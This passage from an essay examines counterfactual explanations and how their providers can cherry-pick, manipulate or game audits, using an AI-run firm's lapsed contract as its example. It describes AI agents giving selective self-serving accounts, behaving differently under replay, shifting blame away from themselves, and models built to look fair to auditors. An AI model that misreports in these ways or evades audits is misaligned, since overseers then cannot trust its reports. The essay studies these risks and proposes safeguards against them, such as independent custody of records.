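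The owner could instead have the answers ranked by what she can change, with the calendar and the software settings ahead of customer demand. But Amgoud and Cooper note that a method restricted to features people can change may produce no explanation. If she can change nothing, the owner should hear that nothing in her power would have saved the contract, and also what somebody else could have changed, since she may be able to persuade them.

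Who should have to make the change is a separate choice. Ganesh and colleagues object that lenders leave applicants with the whole burden of ensuring that advice still works after a model update. In tests on 39 datasets, they found that advice designed to survive updates pushed people towards what the majority does and left them with fewer options. They propose that a lender with several equally good replacement models should choose one under which its earlier advice still works. Similarly, if the purchasing firm has told a supplier to renew its certificates 90 days early, it could keep that requirement when it replaces the compliance agent.

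For an owner who wants to prevent the next lapse, it makes sense to start with what she can change and then compare the expense and risk of each option. These should be listed separately, because a single score would hide the trade-off she has to make. If many options remain, a varied sample is better than the three cheapest, which may be versions of the same idea. The investigator should also tell her roughly how many answers were left out and why. For the lapsed contract, the investigator can give her both answers and leave none out.

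## Can whoever supplies the explanation choose the one that suits them?

An honest investigator would tell the owner both ways her contract could have survived. If the scheduling agent wrote the account instead, it could report only that the contract would still be in force if the forecast had reached 100 and there had been no compliance hold. This is true, but the owner might then work on forecasting and compliance and never learn that weekly reviews alone would have been enough.

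The agent could get the same result by changing the question. If it explains why the contract lapsed rather than renewing automatically, the only correct answer is the forecast and the hold. It could also rank the possible changes by cost, which would put weekly reviews last. If the firm's agents behaved better in a replay than in their daily work, the replay would also mislead her.

Whoever supplies the explanation can choose which true counterfactual to present, which foil to use, or how to measure closeness. They can also shape the system so that tests on it give favorable results. A safeguard against one of these may do nothing to prevent the others.

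### What counts as cherry-picking?

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that a lender has a lot of freedom in how it explains a refusal. It can't usefully describe every change that would have led to approval, so it has to choose some. Unlike a lawyer acting for the applicant, it has no duty to choose them in the applicant's interest.

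In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) describe how providers could exploit their choice of explanation to hide discrimination, avoid blame, promote their beliefs or make money. To make money, for example, a provider might tell a rejected job applicant that knowing Python would have got them an interview, and show an advertisement for a Python course next to the explanation. Goethals and her co-authors also found that, for one rejected credit application, a provider could include any feature in the explanation by switching methods.

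*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines cherry-picking in terms of a procedure, which consists of the models, the methods for generating explanations, and a ranking with a rule for breaking ties. For each case, the procedure produces a set of candidate explanations. The provider is cherry-picking if it reports any candidate except the one ranked first.

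In one fictional example, Bob's model refuses Alice a loan. Bob tells her that she would have got it if she had earned €10,000 more and worked for two more years. She gets a raise, applies again two years later, and succeeds. But she would also have got the loan the first time if she had identified as male. Bob had said he preferred explanations with fewer changes, so by his own rule he should have told her about gender.

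The definition does not depend on motive, so it also covers a provider who overlooks the top candidate through carelessness. It also assumes that the ranking is good. If Bob's rule had been to prefer changes that applicants can make, he could have given Alice the same answer without cherry-picking, and she would still have been unaware of the role her gender played.

### Choosing the measure or the foil

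A provider can also look at the candidates first and decide afterwards how to rank them. In another of Hinns and colleagues' examples, the applicant is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Two of the five candidate explanations are:

| What would have had to differ | Number of changes | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| An income of €28,000, and being a man | 2 | 1.044 |
| An income of €26,000, a permanent job, and being 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

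The distances come from a standard formula that puts every change on a common scale. The explanation that mentions gender ranks first by fewest changes, and the other ranks first by shortest distance. Both rankings are defensible. Someone who sees only the explanation that leaves gender out, along with the distance formula, cannot tell that the lender chose the formula to keep gender out of the answer.

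The scale used to compare changes in different features leaves room for choice. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender whose data make a year in the same job equivalent to $5,000 of income, and a competitor whose data make it equivalent to $10,000. The two lenders could give the same applicant different advice without either acting improperly.

Barocas and colleagues also give an example of a provider choosing the foil. A lender decides whether to lend and at what interest rate. It could tell an applicant what would have got them a loan at the rate most profitable to the lender. An applicant who wanted a cheaper loan would not learn how to get one, and might assume that there was only one rate.

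People can choose an explanation that suits them without bad intentions. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, compare the practice to "p-hacking", in which scientists adjust an analysis until the result looks statistically significant, sometimes without meaning to mislead anyone. Similarly, someone who searches thousands of counterfactuals for a helpful one may stop at one they like.

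They worry most about explanations designed to give people something to act on, because these can shift responsibility onto the person who receives them. In their deliberately silly example, a fire spreads through an apartment building because the landlord broke regulations by using flammable materials. The landlord tells the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept furniture and books away from the walls and installed several fountains. That may be true, and the tenants could take these precautions in their next apartment, but they would not learn that the landlord had broken the rules.

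### Could an auditor tell?

Hinns and colleagues asked what an outside auditor could detect at each of three levels of access. With full access, the auditor has the provider's code, models, methods, random seeds and stated ranking. With partial access, the auditor has only some of these. At the lowest level, the auditor sees only the explanations.

They used Adult, a dataset of US census records, and a provider that avoided any explanation that involved changing a person's sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor with full access can sometimes catch this provider. When the provider claimed to rank explanations by distance, some of the explanations it gave for the first ten people were visibly worse than others it could have given.

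But when the provider claimed to prefer the fewest changes, many candidates tied, and the auditor would have found nothing wrong in those ten cases. A better explanation existed in eight of the first 100 cases. If that rate held generally, an auditor who checked ten people at random would have about a 43% chance of finding no such case, and would need to check 36 people to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

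An auditor with partial access may not be able to tell from the quality of the explanations whether a provider is avoiding some answers, because avoiding them doesn't always make the explanations worse. Hinns and colleagues compared a search that could change any feature with one that could not change the sensitive features. They made 100 such comparisons, each averaged over the same 500 people, and in 25 of them the restricted search needed fewer changes on average. Their method stops at the first answer that works, so a restricted search sometimes finds a better one. Changing the random seed often made more difference than the restriction did.

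An auditor who sees only the explanations can hardly ever detect cherry-picking unless the provider claims to use a very simple model. Suppose a lender says it adds up points for income and gender, but its explanations imply that a higher income helps one sex and hurts the other. No such points system could have produced all of these explanations, so the lender has left something out.

Even full access doesn't guarantee that an auditor can tell whether the provider cherry-picked an explanation. Finding a single better candidate proves cherry-picking, but clearing the provider requires showing that no candidate is better. The provider may also have tried other methods without disclosing them. If the auditor re-runs the stated procedure and gets the reported explanation, that shows the procedure could have produced it, but not what else the provider saw and discarded.

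These experiments cover one dataset, one type of model and mainly one family of methods, so the percentages would differ elsewhere. The same difficulty arises wherever nobody can list all the candidate explanations. The owner's contract is much easier to check, because anyone with the renewal rules can work out both minimal change sets in a few minutes and notice that one is missing. She is more exposed to a selective explanation when a language model bases a forecast on 40 pages of sales reports and someone tells her which sentence would have changed the forecast.

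### Systems that look better under test

*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed that a model's owner could design the model itself to mislead an auditor. Its models used German credit records and data on crime in US communities. An auditor applying common counterfactual methods to them would usually have found that both groups, such as men and women, needed changes of similar size to get a better result. But after a slight alteration to the favored group's data, such as a half-year change in a man's age, the same methods found much smaller changes for that group.

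The favored group's changes became 20 times smaller in one of the eight combinations of dataset and method, and between 1.8 and 4.5 times smaller in the other seven. The models were at most 3.3 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones, so an auditor could not have relied on poor accuracy as a warning.

Slack and colleagues found three partial defenses: starting the search from a randomly altered version of the case, searching over fewer features, and using a smaller model. The random start cut the 20-fold advantage to 1.2-fold. All of this applies to methods that search outwards from a case step by step. If an auditor can check every combination of factors, as with the contract, the starting point doesn't matter.

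A company can also watch what its auditors test. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scams, ran the same searches, and deleted the advertisements it found.

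Godinot and colleagues calculate that in an audit of 400 cases, split equally between two groups, a provider could hide one percentage point of excess difference in approval rates by falsifying only two answers. If the auditor already knew the right answers to 20 of the 400, the chance of catching at least one false answer would be about 10%. They propose making the provider answer a much larger set of questions and using cryptography to hide from it which answers the auditor reads. The provider would then have to falsify many more answers, which would make it easier to catch.

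The owner has a simpler warning sign if her contract lapsed but renews every time she replays her agents without changing anything. The lapse may have been a fluke, the engineer may have restored the wrong state, or the agents may be behaving differently because they can tell it is a replay.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026) draw on more than 300 publications in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* to argue for a stronger conclusion, that no method that explains a model after the fact can certify that the model judges different groups by the same criteria. A central part of their argument is that observations alone can't show what would happen under an intervention unless we make causal assumptions. This is less of a problem for an owner who can intervene in her own firm, as long as its agents behave normally during the test.

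### When nobody has a decision to defend

No one at the purchasing firm chose to lose the supplier, so no one has that choice to hide, but contributors can still prefer not to be the one who gets replaced. Goethals and colleagues point out that providers of explanations can exploit what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the "problem of many hands". When many people and factors contribute to a result, explanations can point to different contributors and each may be correct. Even independent experts flag different steps, as In and colleagues found, so a self-serving choice of explanation need not look suspicious.

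Some evidence suggests that AI agents' accounts favor the agent giving them. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, wrote up 200 failures in which either the agent or its circumstances could have been at fault. Six models judged each failure twice, once in the role of the agent and once as an outside reviewer. When the failure involved two agents, the models blamed circumstances as the agent but blamed the agent as the reviewer in 23–31% of cases, and did the reverse in only 3–10%. The experiment shows that the role influences the account, but it doesn't show which account is mistaken, because the failures had no right answer.

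The effect was smaller in some settings. When the failure involved an agent and a human user, GPT-5.1 shifted the blame this way in only 5% of cases, and in 94% it blamed the agent in both roles. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models were more likely to miss bad or risky actions when the conversation presented those actions as the models' own.

Humans may be more prone than AI agents to choose the explanation that suits them. In a game for pairs in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), the human partner in the safer position claimed 47% of the credit for successes but accepted only 30% of the blame for failures. For AI agents in the safer position, both figures were about 43%.

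An agent can also deflect blame without being biased in its own favour. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, simulated a supply chain of six agents, planted a fault at one step, and asked each agent to report anything suspicious. When each agent worked for a different company, those running on GPT-4.1 Mini correctly identified the source 6.1% of the time if it was their own company and 37.2% if it was another. The pattern was much the same when a single company ran the whole chain, which suggests that self-protection was not the cause. The agent at the faulty step saw the problem in its incoming material and attributed it to an earlier step.

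The compliance agent could make a similar mistake about the contract. It placed its hold after the low forecast came in, so it might sincerely report that the contract was heading for manual review anyway. That is true, but the owner would not learn from it that the hold would have sent the contract to review even with a better forecast.

### Are stated reasons any safer?

The owner could ask the agents for their reasons instead, but reasons are easier to invent. If the scheduling agent says it chose monthly reviews to save time, she can't directly check whether it considered time at all. Kalyvas and colleagues note that models' explanations of themselves are easy to obtain and often sound convincing. If she asks for the firm's reason for dropping the supplier, she may get a plausible answer even though the firm had no reason.

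A false counterfactual is riskier for the provider because it implies a prediction that the owner can test. If the scheduling agent claims that weekly reviews would have made no difference, the owner can restore them and run the process again.

She can sometimes test a reason by turning it into a counterfactual. If the scheduling agent changed weekly reviews to monthly ones to save time, it should keep them weekly when she tells it that they take no time. If it still makes them monthly, she has grounds to doubt its explanation. If it keeps them weekly, the explanation may be true, but there could also have been a second reason that the agent left out.

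Testing an explanation does not reveal what it omits, though. The claim that a higher forecast and no hold would have saved the contract will pass every replay, even if the agent reported only that out of self-interest. To catch the omission, the owner has to test something the agent didn't report.

### What would protect the owner?

She can set the procedure before anything goes wrong. For instance, she could require the account of any lost contract to list every minimal change set with up to two changes, drawn from an agreed list of factors, with the cost of each. The scheduling agent would then break a clear rule if it left out the weekly reviews. Hinns and colleagues recommend something similar for industries such as banking, with shared standards for ranking explanations and limits on who chooses the random seeds.

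Cryptography can help enforce such a rule. In *ExpProof* (2025), a bank commits in advance to its model and can also commit to the settings of its explanation method. Each explanation comes with a proof that the bank used what it committed to. The customer can check the proof without seeing inside the model. *ExpProof* works with LIME, a method that scores the importance of each feature, so someone would have to adapt it for counterfactuals.

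A fixed procedure suits loans better than outcomes that no one decided, because a bank knows what it will have to explain. The owner may not have thought of the review calendar when she wrote her list of factors. She should be able to add factors later, with a record of who added each one and when.

It also helps if the principal chooses the foil. A lender could ask applicants what interest rate they want before explaining how to get a loan. But a principal can't choose a foil she doesn't know about, and the owner may not realize that automatic renewal and renewal by hand are different outcomes. Whoever writes the account should therefore state which foil it uses and what the other possibilities were.

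Asking repeated questions is a good option for her. Barocas and colleagues warn that applicants who can explore enough changes will eventually reveal the lender's whole model, which lenders want to keep secret. The purchasing firm doesn't need to keep its model secret from its own owner. With 30 factors, covering every change to one factor and every pair of changes would take 465 questions, which software could ask for her. She would still miss any repair that needed three or more changes.

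Reproducible runs let the person receiving an explanation confirm that it is true. They don't show what the provider tried and left out, so the replay software should automatically save every run, including unreported ones. An engineer who tried 40 changes and reported two would then have to explain why the other 38 were left out.

### Who keeps the records?

All of these safeguards fail if the agents under investigation control the evidence. Arslan measured this effect by giving an AI auditor either the agents' reports or the original documents from the same runs. With agents running on GPT-4.1 Mini, the auditor found the source of the fault in 26.0% of runs from the reports and in 63.9% from the documents. With agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, whose suggestions were more often right, the two rates were almost the same (63.2% and 63.3%).

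The auditor did worst when an independent check was most needed. In runs where none of the GPT-4.1 Mini agents had named the true source, it found the source in 60.3% of cases from the documents but only 4.1% from the reports. Guessing at random among the five possible steps would have been right 20% of the time. False alarms also spread from the agents to the auditor. In runs with no fault where an agent had wrongly reported one, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4% of cases for one set of agents and 62.6% for the other.

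Much of the harm came from a single line in each report, where the agent named the source it suspected. When Arslan deleted only that line, the auditor's success rate rose from 4.1% to 45.2% in the runs where the agents were wrong, but fell from 70.5% to 55.7% where an agent had named the true source. The owner could get some of both benefits by having an auditor reach a conclusion from the original records before reading what the agents think.

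These chains were synthetic, and no run had more than one planted fault. For the lapsed contract, there is no fault to find, and an auditor who relied on the agents' reports would have even less evidence. The original records would at least include the change to the calendar, which the scheduling agent might leave out of its report.

Even with independent custody, the owner should still consult the agents. In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) had the agents in a failed system vote on what had gone wrong. When each agent reviewed the run by itself and voted privately, the combined vote beat a single AI evaluator in all nine combinations of model and test, by up to 50 percentage points. When the agents read one another's assessments before voting, they tended to blame the same agent, often wrongly. Letting them question each other did not fix this. So the owner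 should collect each agent's account of the lapse before any of them has read another's.

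## What do reasons give a principal that counterfactuals do not?

The owner of the purchasing firm knows two ways her contract could have survived, but she may still feel that nobody has told her why she lost it. Whether she is missing anything depends on what she wants the explanation for. She may want to prevent another lapse, predict which contract will lapse next, judge whether the firm should have kept this one, hold someone accountable, or get the contract back.

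### What the owner might want

To prevent a repeat, the principal mainly needs to know what would have changed the outcome. Weekly reviews would have saved this contract and would protect the next one. But the scheduling agent switched to monthly reviews because they take less time. If she restores weekly reviews and leaves the agent under the same pressure to save time, it may well switch back.

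The owner can mostly predict the next lapse from the renewal rules and the calendar. Reasons help when an agent uses its judgment. Suppose the compliance agent places a hold whenever a supplier's certificate has less than 90 days left. The owner could discover the 90-day limit by changing the date and re-running the agent, but she wouldn't learn why the limit is there. If she knows the agent chose 90 days because certificates take that long to renew, she can predict that it will probably accept 30 days once renewals get faster.

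To judge whether the outcome was justified, she needs normative reasons. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen distinguish a *normative reason*, which justifies an act, from a *motivating reason*, which moves an agent to act. Nobody had a motivating reason for letting the contract lapse, but there could still be a normative reason for being without it, for example if the supplier was about to go bankrupt. Weekly reviews would have saved the contract whether the supplier was good or terrible, so she can't learn from that counterfactual which kind she lost. She has to weigh the case for and against the supplier, which she can do even if nobody did so at the time.

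Holding someone answerable is harder. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) point out that people "blame people, not physics", so they must first establish that an agent caused the outcome. Difference-makers help the owner do this by leading her to the scheduling agent. But what she can hold against the agent depends on its reasons. If it considered the expiring contracts and thought the saving was worth the risk, she can dispute its judgment. If it never considered them, the fault may lie with whoever gave it control of the calendar without telling it about expiry dates, possibly the owner herself.

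To get the contract back, the supplier needs both a counterfactual and a rule. It can't demand reinstatement just because weekly reviews would have saved the contract, since the firm was free to hold monthly ones. But if the firm had promised weekly reviews, the same counterfactual would show that the supplier lost the contract because the firm broke its promise.

### Changing the next result or revoking the last one

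Most research on the purpose of explanations is about people who receive an automated decision, such as rejected job applicants. In the contract case, the supplier is the recipient, and the owner needs an explanation partly so that she can give the supplier one.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, separate three purposes. *Justification* concerns whether an organization should be using a model, and it mostly falls to experts, who look at the model's whole track record. *Recourse* helps a person get a better decision next time. *Contestation* helps a person demand that someone revoke a past decision, or at least review it, and the evidence for it only has to show a possibility of error serious enough to start a review.

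People usually need different counterfactuals for recourse and contestation. For recourse, they need counterfactuals about features they can change. An applicant who hears that one more internship would have got them an interview can do an internship. To contest a decision, people need counterfactuals about features it should not have depended on, which are often features they can't change. An applicant who would have got the interview if they had been white has strong grounds for a complaint, even though they can't change their race.

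The best counterfactual for contesting a decision doesn't have to be the one with the smallest change. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, Kenji would have got a job if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. They argue that he should be able to rely on the second counterfactual even if the employer's formula ranks the extra year as the smaller change. This holds whether or not race was the main reason for his rejection, so an explanation that gave him only the main reason could omit the fact he needed.

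Counterfactual explanations can fail to reveal several kinds of error:

- **Discrimination on a combination of features.** A model might reject someone who would have succeeded as a white man, but not if only their race or only their gender had been different. With ten such features, each with one alternative value, there are 1,023 combinations to check.
- **A pattern that doesn't fit the person.** A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and that he would not be if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, and patients with that condition tend to have too much. The counterfactual is true of the model, and he needs medical knowledge to see that the prediction may be wrong.
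- **Wrong data.** A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. She would spot the mistake if the bank told her what ratio would have been low enough, but not if it told her about some other change. It would be simpler for the bank to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

If the hospital told Yaojun that his diet matters because of iron, that reason would make it much easier for him to see why the prediction might not apply to him.

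The supplier can also miss an error if it asks only about the lapsed contract. Suppose the compliance agent placed its hold because the supplier's director was born abroad. The low forecast would have sent the contract to manual review anyway, so it is false that the contract would have renewed if the director had been born locally. To discover the error, the supplier would have to ask why there was a hold rather than no hold, or learn the compliance agent's reason.

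Huang and Grote's remedy is to let people query the model repeatedly with their own questions. Kenji could then test his suspicion about race, regardless of what the employer had chosen to tell him. The number of questions would have to be limited, partly because the answers could reveal private information about other people.

People may also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with unexplained headaches who knows their own habits but not which one matters. They therefore suggest giving people a case worker who understands the model and the law. This makes counterfactual explanations much more expensive than their supporters had hoped, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is acceptable. The owner can ask as many questions as she likes, but she may need similar help choosing them.

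### Is there a right to an explanation?

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Vredenburgh argues that people have a moral right to explanations from institutions they can't easily avoid, such as courts, welfare agencies and many employers. The right protects *informed self-advocacy*, Vredenburgh's term for the ability to influence an institution's rules, plan around them, and get mistakes corrected.

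One of Vredenburgh's examples is Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every employer used a personality test and rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family and would not realize from a test score alone that they might have a case. Vredenburgh thinks applicants also need to know why the employer considers the test relevant, because only then can they challenge it.

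This is a demand for normative reasons. Vredenburgh does not think people usually need the motivating reasons behind a particular decision. The Australian government once issued welfare debt notices by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over the year, so people with seasonal work got many false notices. Once they knew the method, they could correct the mistakes without knowing more about how their own notice was produced.

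That suits outcomes nobody decided rather well, because a rule can have a justification even when nobody decided its result. But although the forecast threshold, the routine holds and the monthly calendar may each have a good justification, nobody ever had to justify the combination. An owner who collects all three justifications still has none for an arrangement in which contracts expire while they wait for a review.

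Critics doubt that institutions can supply what such a right requires. Taylor (2024), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that difference-makers are not always enough. If a lender refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long loan history, it matters why the lender looks at loan history. A long history may be a sign of responsible borrowing, or it may just go with being rich, which is a less fair basis for lending. But Taylor doubts that an automated system has reasons to give, and compares asking for them to asking a cloud why it rained. Difference-makers can also be hard to extract from complex systems, and a full right to explanation would require far more openness than anyone ever asked of bank managers.

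Taylor suggests judging automated systems by their outcomes instead. If a lender's decisions keep favoring the rich, that alone justifies a response, whatever the basis for the decisions. The owner could do the same. If two-thirds of the contracts that go to manual review lapse, she can see that something is wrong without asking for anyone's reasons. But she can't work out from that figure what to change, and it doesn't help an individual supplier that wants its contract back. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well information about outcomes would protect an individual's ability to act.

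The comparison with the cloud seems stronger for a whole firm than for a single agent. A scheduling agent that compares two calendars and picks the quicker one has what we can reasonably call a reason, even if its report of that reason is unreliable. The firm made no comparison when the contract lapsed, so asking for its reason is like asking for the cloud's.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, go further than Taylor. They argue that in most cases a right to an explanation is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people want from it. They also see no good reason to demand more justification of automated decisions than of similar policies elsewhere. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare to support a general right.

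Even if they are correct, the owner doesn't need a right against her own firm, because she can order her agents to keep records and answer questions. The dispute matters more for what she owes the supplier. Vredenburgh's argument is weaker for a supplier than for a welfare claimant, since a supplier usually has other customers.

### What the law asks for

A European case has given counterfactual explanations some legal standing. A mobile phone provider refused someone a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (Taylor Wessing, *ECJ on scoring*, 2025). The customer used the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to request meaningful information about the logic involved.

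In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the organization responsible must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. The court added that it could be appropriate to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result.

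The court's suggestion covers only changes to the person's own data. If it were applied by analogy to the lapsed contract, the supplier would learn about its certificates but not about the firm's review calendar, even though a change to the calendar alone would have saved the contract.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organization bases on certain high-risk AI systems. A person seriously affected by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of "the decision taken". "The deployer", the organization using the system, must provide this explanation, as Douglas (2025) explains in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*.

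It is less clear when people can start to rely on this. The Act's general start date was August 2, 2026, and according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), recent amendments postponed some duties but did not change that date. Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* (2026) reports that the amendments came into force on July 27. The requirements for high-risk uses such as credit scoring now have a final deadline of December 2, 2027, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*. Article 86 depends on a system being high-risk, so organizations could disagree about which date applies to it. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026), deployers also have a grace period before they must tell people that a high-risk system is being used on them. Some people may therefore have a right to an explanation before they have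 any way of knowing it.

US credit law requires lenders to give consumers the "principal reasons" for an adverse decision, as Vredenburgh notes. These reasons need not be anyone's motives. "Your income is too low" identifies a factor that counted against the applicant, but doesn't explain why the lender set the minimum income where it did.

All of these laws assume that some identifiable body made a decision. The GDPR covers automated decisions by the organization that controls the data, the AI Act a deployer's decision, and US credit law a lender's. Suppose an AI-run phone company cuts off a customer because one agent's fraud warning happened to combine with another agent's billing default. The company might claim that nobody decided this. A court would have good grounds for treating the disconnection as the company's decision anyway, because otherwise a firm could escape its duties by dividing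 its work among enough agents.

That would settle who owes the explanation, but not what it should contain. The company could still say which data would have led to a different result, but it would have trouble naming the main elements of a decision that no one took, and might be tempted to make some up.

### Why people expect a reason anyway

O'Laughlin and Malle found that people explain a jointly acting group's behavior with reasons even more often than they do an individual's. Participants wrote their explanations as if a friend had asked them in conversation. The researchers used the same behaviors for individuals and groups, so some participants explained why Nina used drugs and others explained why the high school seniors did.

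In the first experiment, reasons made up 71% of the explanations for individuals and 56% for groups. All the groups were collections of people acting separately, like the seniors. Malle suggests that each member of such a group may have a different reason, so it is easier to mention something in their shared background.

Malle offers several possible explanations for why people give a higher share of reasons when they explain what a group did together. People can easily imagine a committee deliberating, and a joint intention may seem stronger because it has survived disagreements among the members. Formal procedures can also make a group look determined. Propagandists exploit this tendency by describing their opponents as a tightly organized group with a plan.

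The owner of an AI-run firm may be especially inclined to see a plan behind a bad outcome. Experiments in *The Group Knobe Effect* provide evidence that how willing people are to attribute an intention to a group depends on whether a side-effect of its action was good or bad. People also blame groups for bad side-effects more readily than they praise them for good ones. The lapse was a bad side-effect of a calendar change that saved time.

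Seeing the firm as one mind can also distract the owner from the reasons its members did have. According to *The Group-Member Mind Trade-Off*, the more mind people attribute to a group, the less they attribute to its members. An owner who wonders what the firm was thinking may forget to ask the scheduling agent why it changed the calendar.

### What to do when nobody had a reason

For a small loss, the owner probably doesn't need reasons, because she can test difference-makers and act on them. But a firm that asked only what would have changed the outcome could keep repairing its procedures without anyone saying what they were for. *Beyond transparency*, which is about governments, argues that counterfactual explanations leave people dependent on others despite promising to empower them, and that explanations should help to assign responsibility. Neither of the contract's change sets helps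 to assign it.

She could also keep demanding reasons and treat their absence as a fault. There is a good case for this in public administration. In *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue that a government body respects people's agency partly by giving them adequate reasons, and that relying on predictions nobody can explain compromises this ideal. A welfare office that stopped someone's payments and could give no reason would have done something wrong, even if the person did not qualify.

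As a general policy, though, it is too demanding. Nobody in the firm decided how many of its suppliers have names beginning with M, and nobody should have. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) points out that even in government, some matters are too simple or minor to need a full explanation. A driver caught on video running a red light needs only a description of what happened.

Demanding the firm's reason also encourages agents to invent one. *Groups as fictional agents* argues that we understand a group better through its members' aims than by treating the group itself as an agent. With that approach, the owner would at least be right to look to her agents, although none of them had any aims concerning the supplier.

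The demand makes sense if she directs it at the firm's design, which was faulty because it allowed an important contract to end without anyone deciding to end it. She can correct that by requiring a decision before each important contract expires, which is more useful than questioning the agents afterwards about a decision they never made.

But she can't foresee every outcome that will need a decision. A third possibility is to require someone to review important outcomes after they happen and either adopt them or try to undo them. Suppose the contract lapses on March 1. On March 15, the owner compares the old supplier with its competitors, finds one that is 10% cheaper and just as reliable, and decides not to renew. From then on, the firm has a reason for being without the contract and someone who can defend it.

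Malle's account of groups supports the idea that a formal step like this can matter. A dean who hears that a department prefers one job candidate will want to know whether the members have voted, because their individual preferences are not yet the department's decision. Malle also notes that groups often take a final vote even when earlier votes have settled the matter. The final vote commits the members and leaves a public record of what the group intends.

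The obvious objection is that the owner's reason explains nothing about how the contract was lost. Savulescu and colleagues similarly argue that software that explains a model's output after the fact is supposed to give motivating reasons but gives normative ones at most.

The objection is correct about March 1. The contract would have lapsed that day even if the competitor had been 10% more expensive, so the price doesn't explain the lapse. But the price does explain why the firm still had no contract on March 16, because the owner would have tried to win the supplier back if the competitor had been more expensive. Her reason is a motivating reason for a later decision, and it is misleading only if someone gives it as the reason for the lapse.

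A year later, an agent summarizing the firm's history could easily make the mistake of writing that the firm dropped the supplier over price, and nobody would then see a need to fix the calendar. The record should therefore keep the lapse and its difference-makers separate from the March 15 decision and its reasons, with a date on each.

An owner can also adopt an outcome without having a reason for it. If she approves a list of 60 outcomes in ten minutes, she has spent an average of ten seconds on each and probably doesn't have a reason for any of them. Malle similarly doubts that a vote by a tenth of a group expresses the whole group's intention when most members neither know nor care about the issue. The owner could test her reviews by having someone add a few outcomes that she clearly ought to reverse. If she approves those too, her approval of the others is little evidence that she has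 reasons for them.

Some outcomes can't be adopted because nobody can undo them. If the supplier has already promised its whole output to a competitor, the owner can't choose to keep the supplier. She can still compensate someone or change the calendar, but her reasons for doing so won't be reasons for losing the supplier.

Unlike a counterfactual, a review gives the supplier a chance to change the owner's mind while the loss is still reversible. The supplier can tell her that her price comparison left out delivery costs. Before March 15, the supplier had nobody at the firm to persuade, because nobody there had taken a view.
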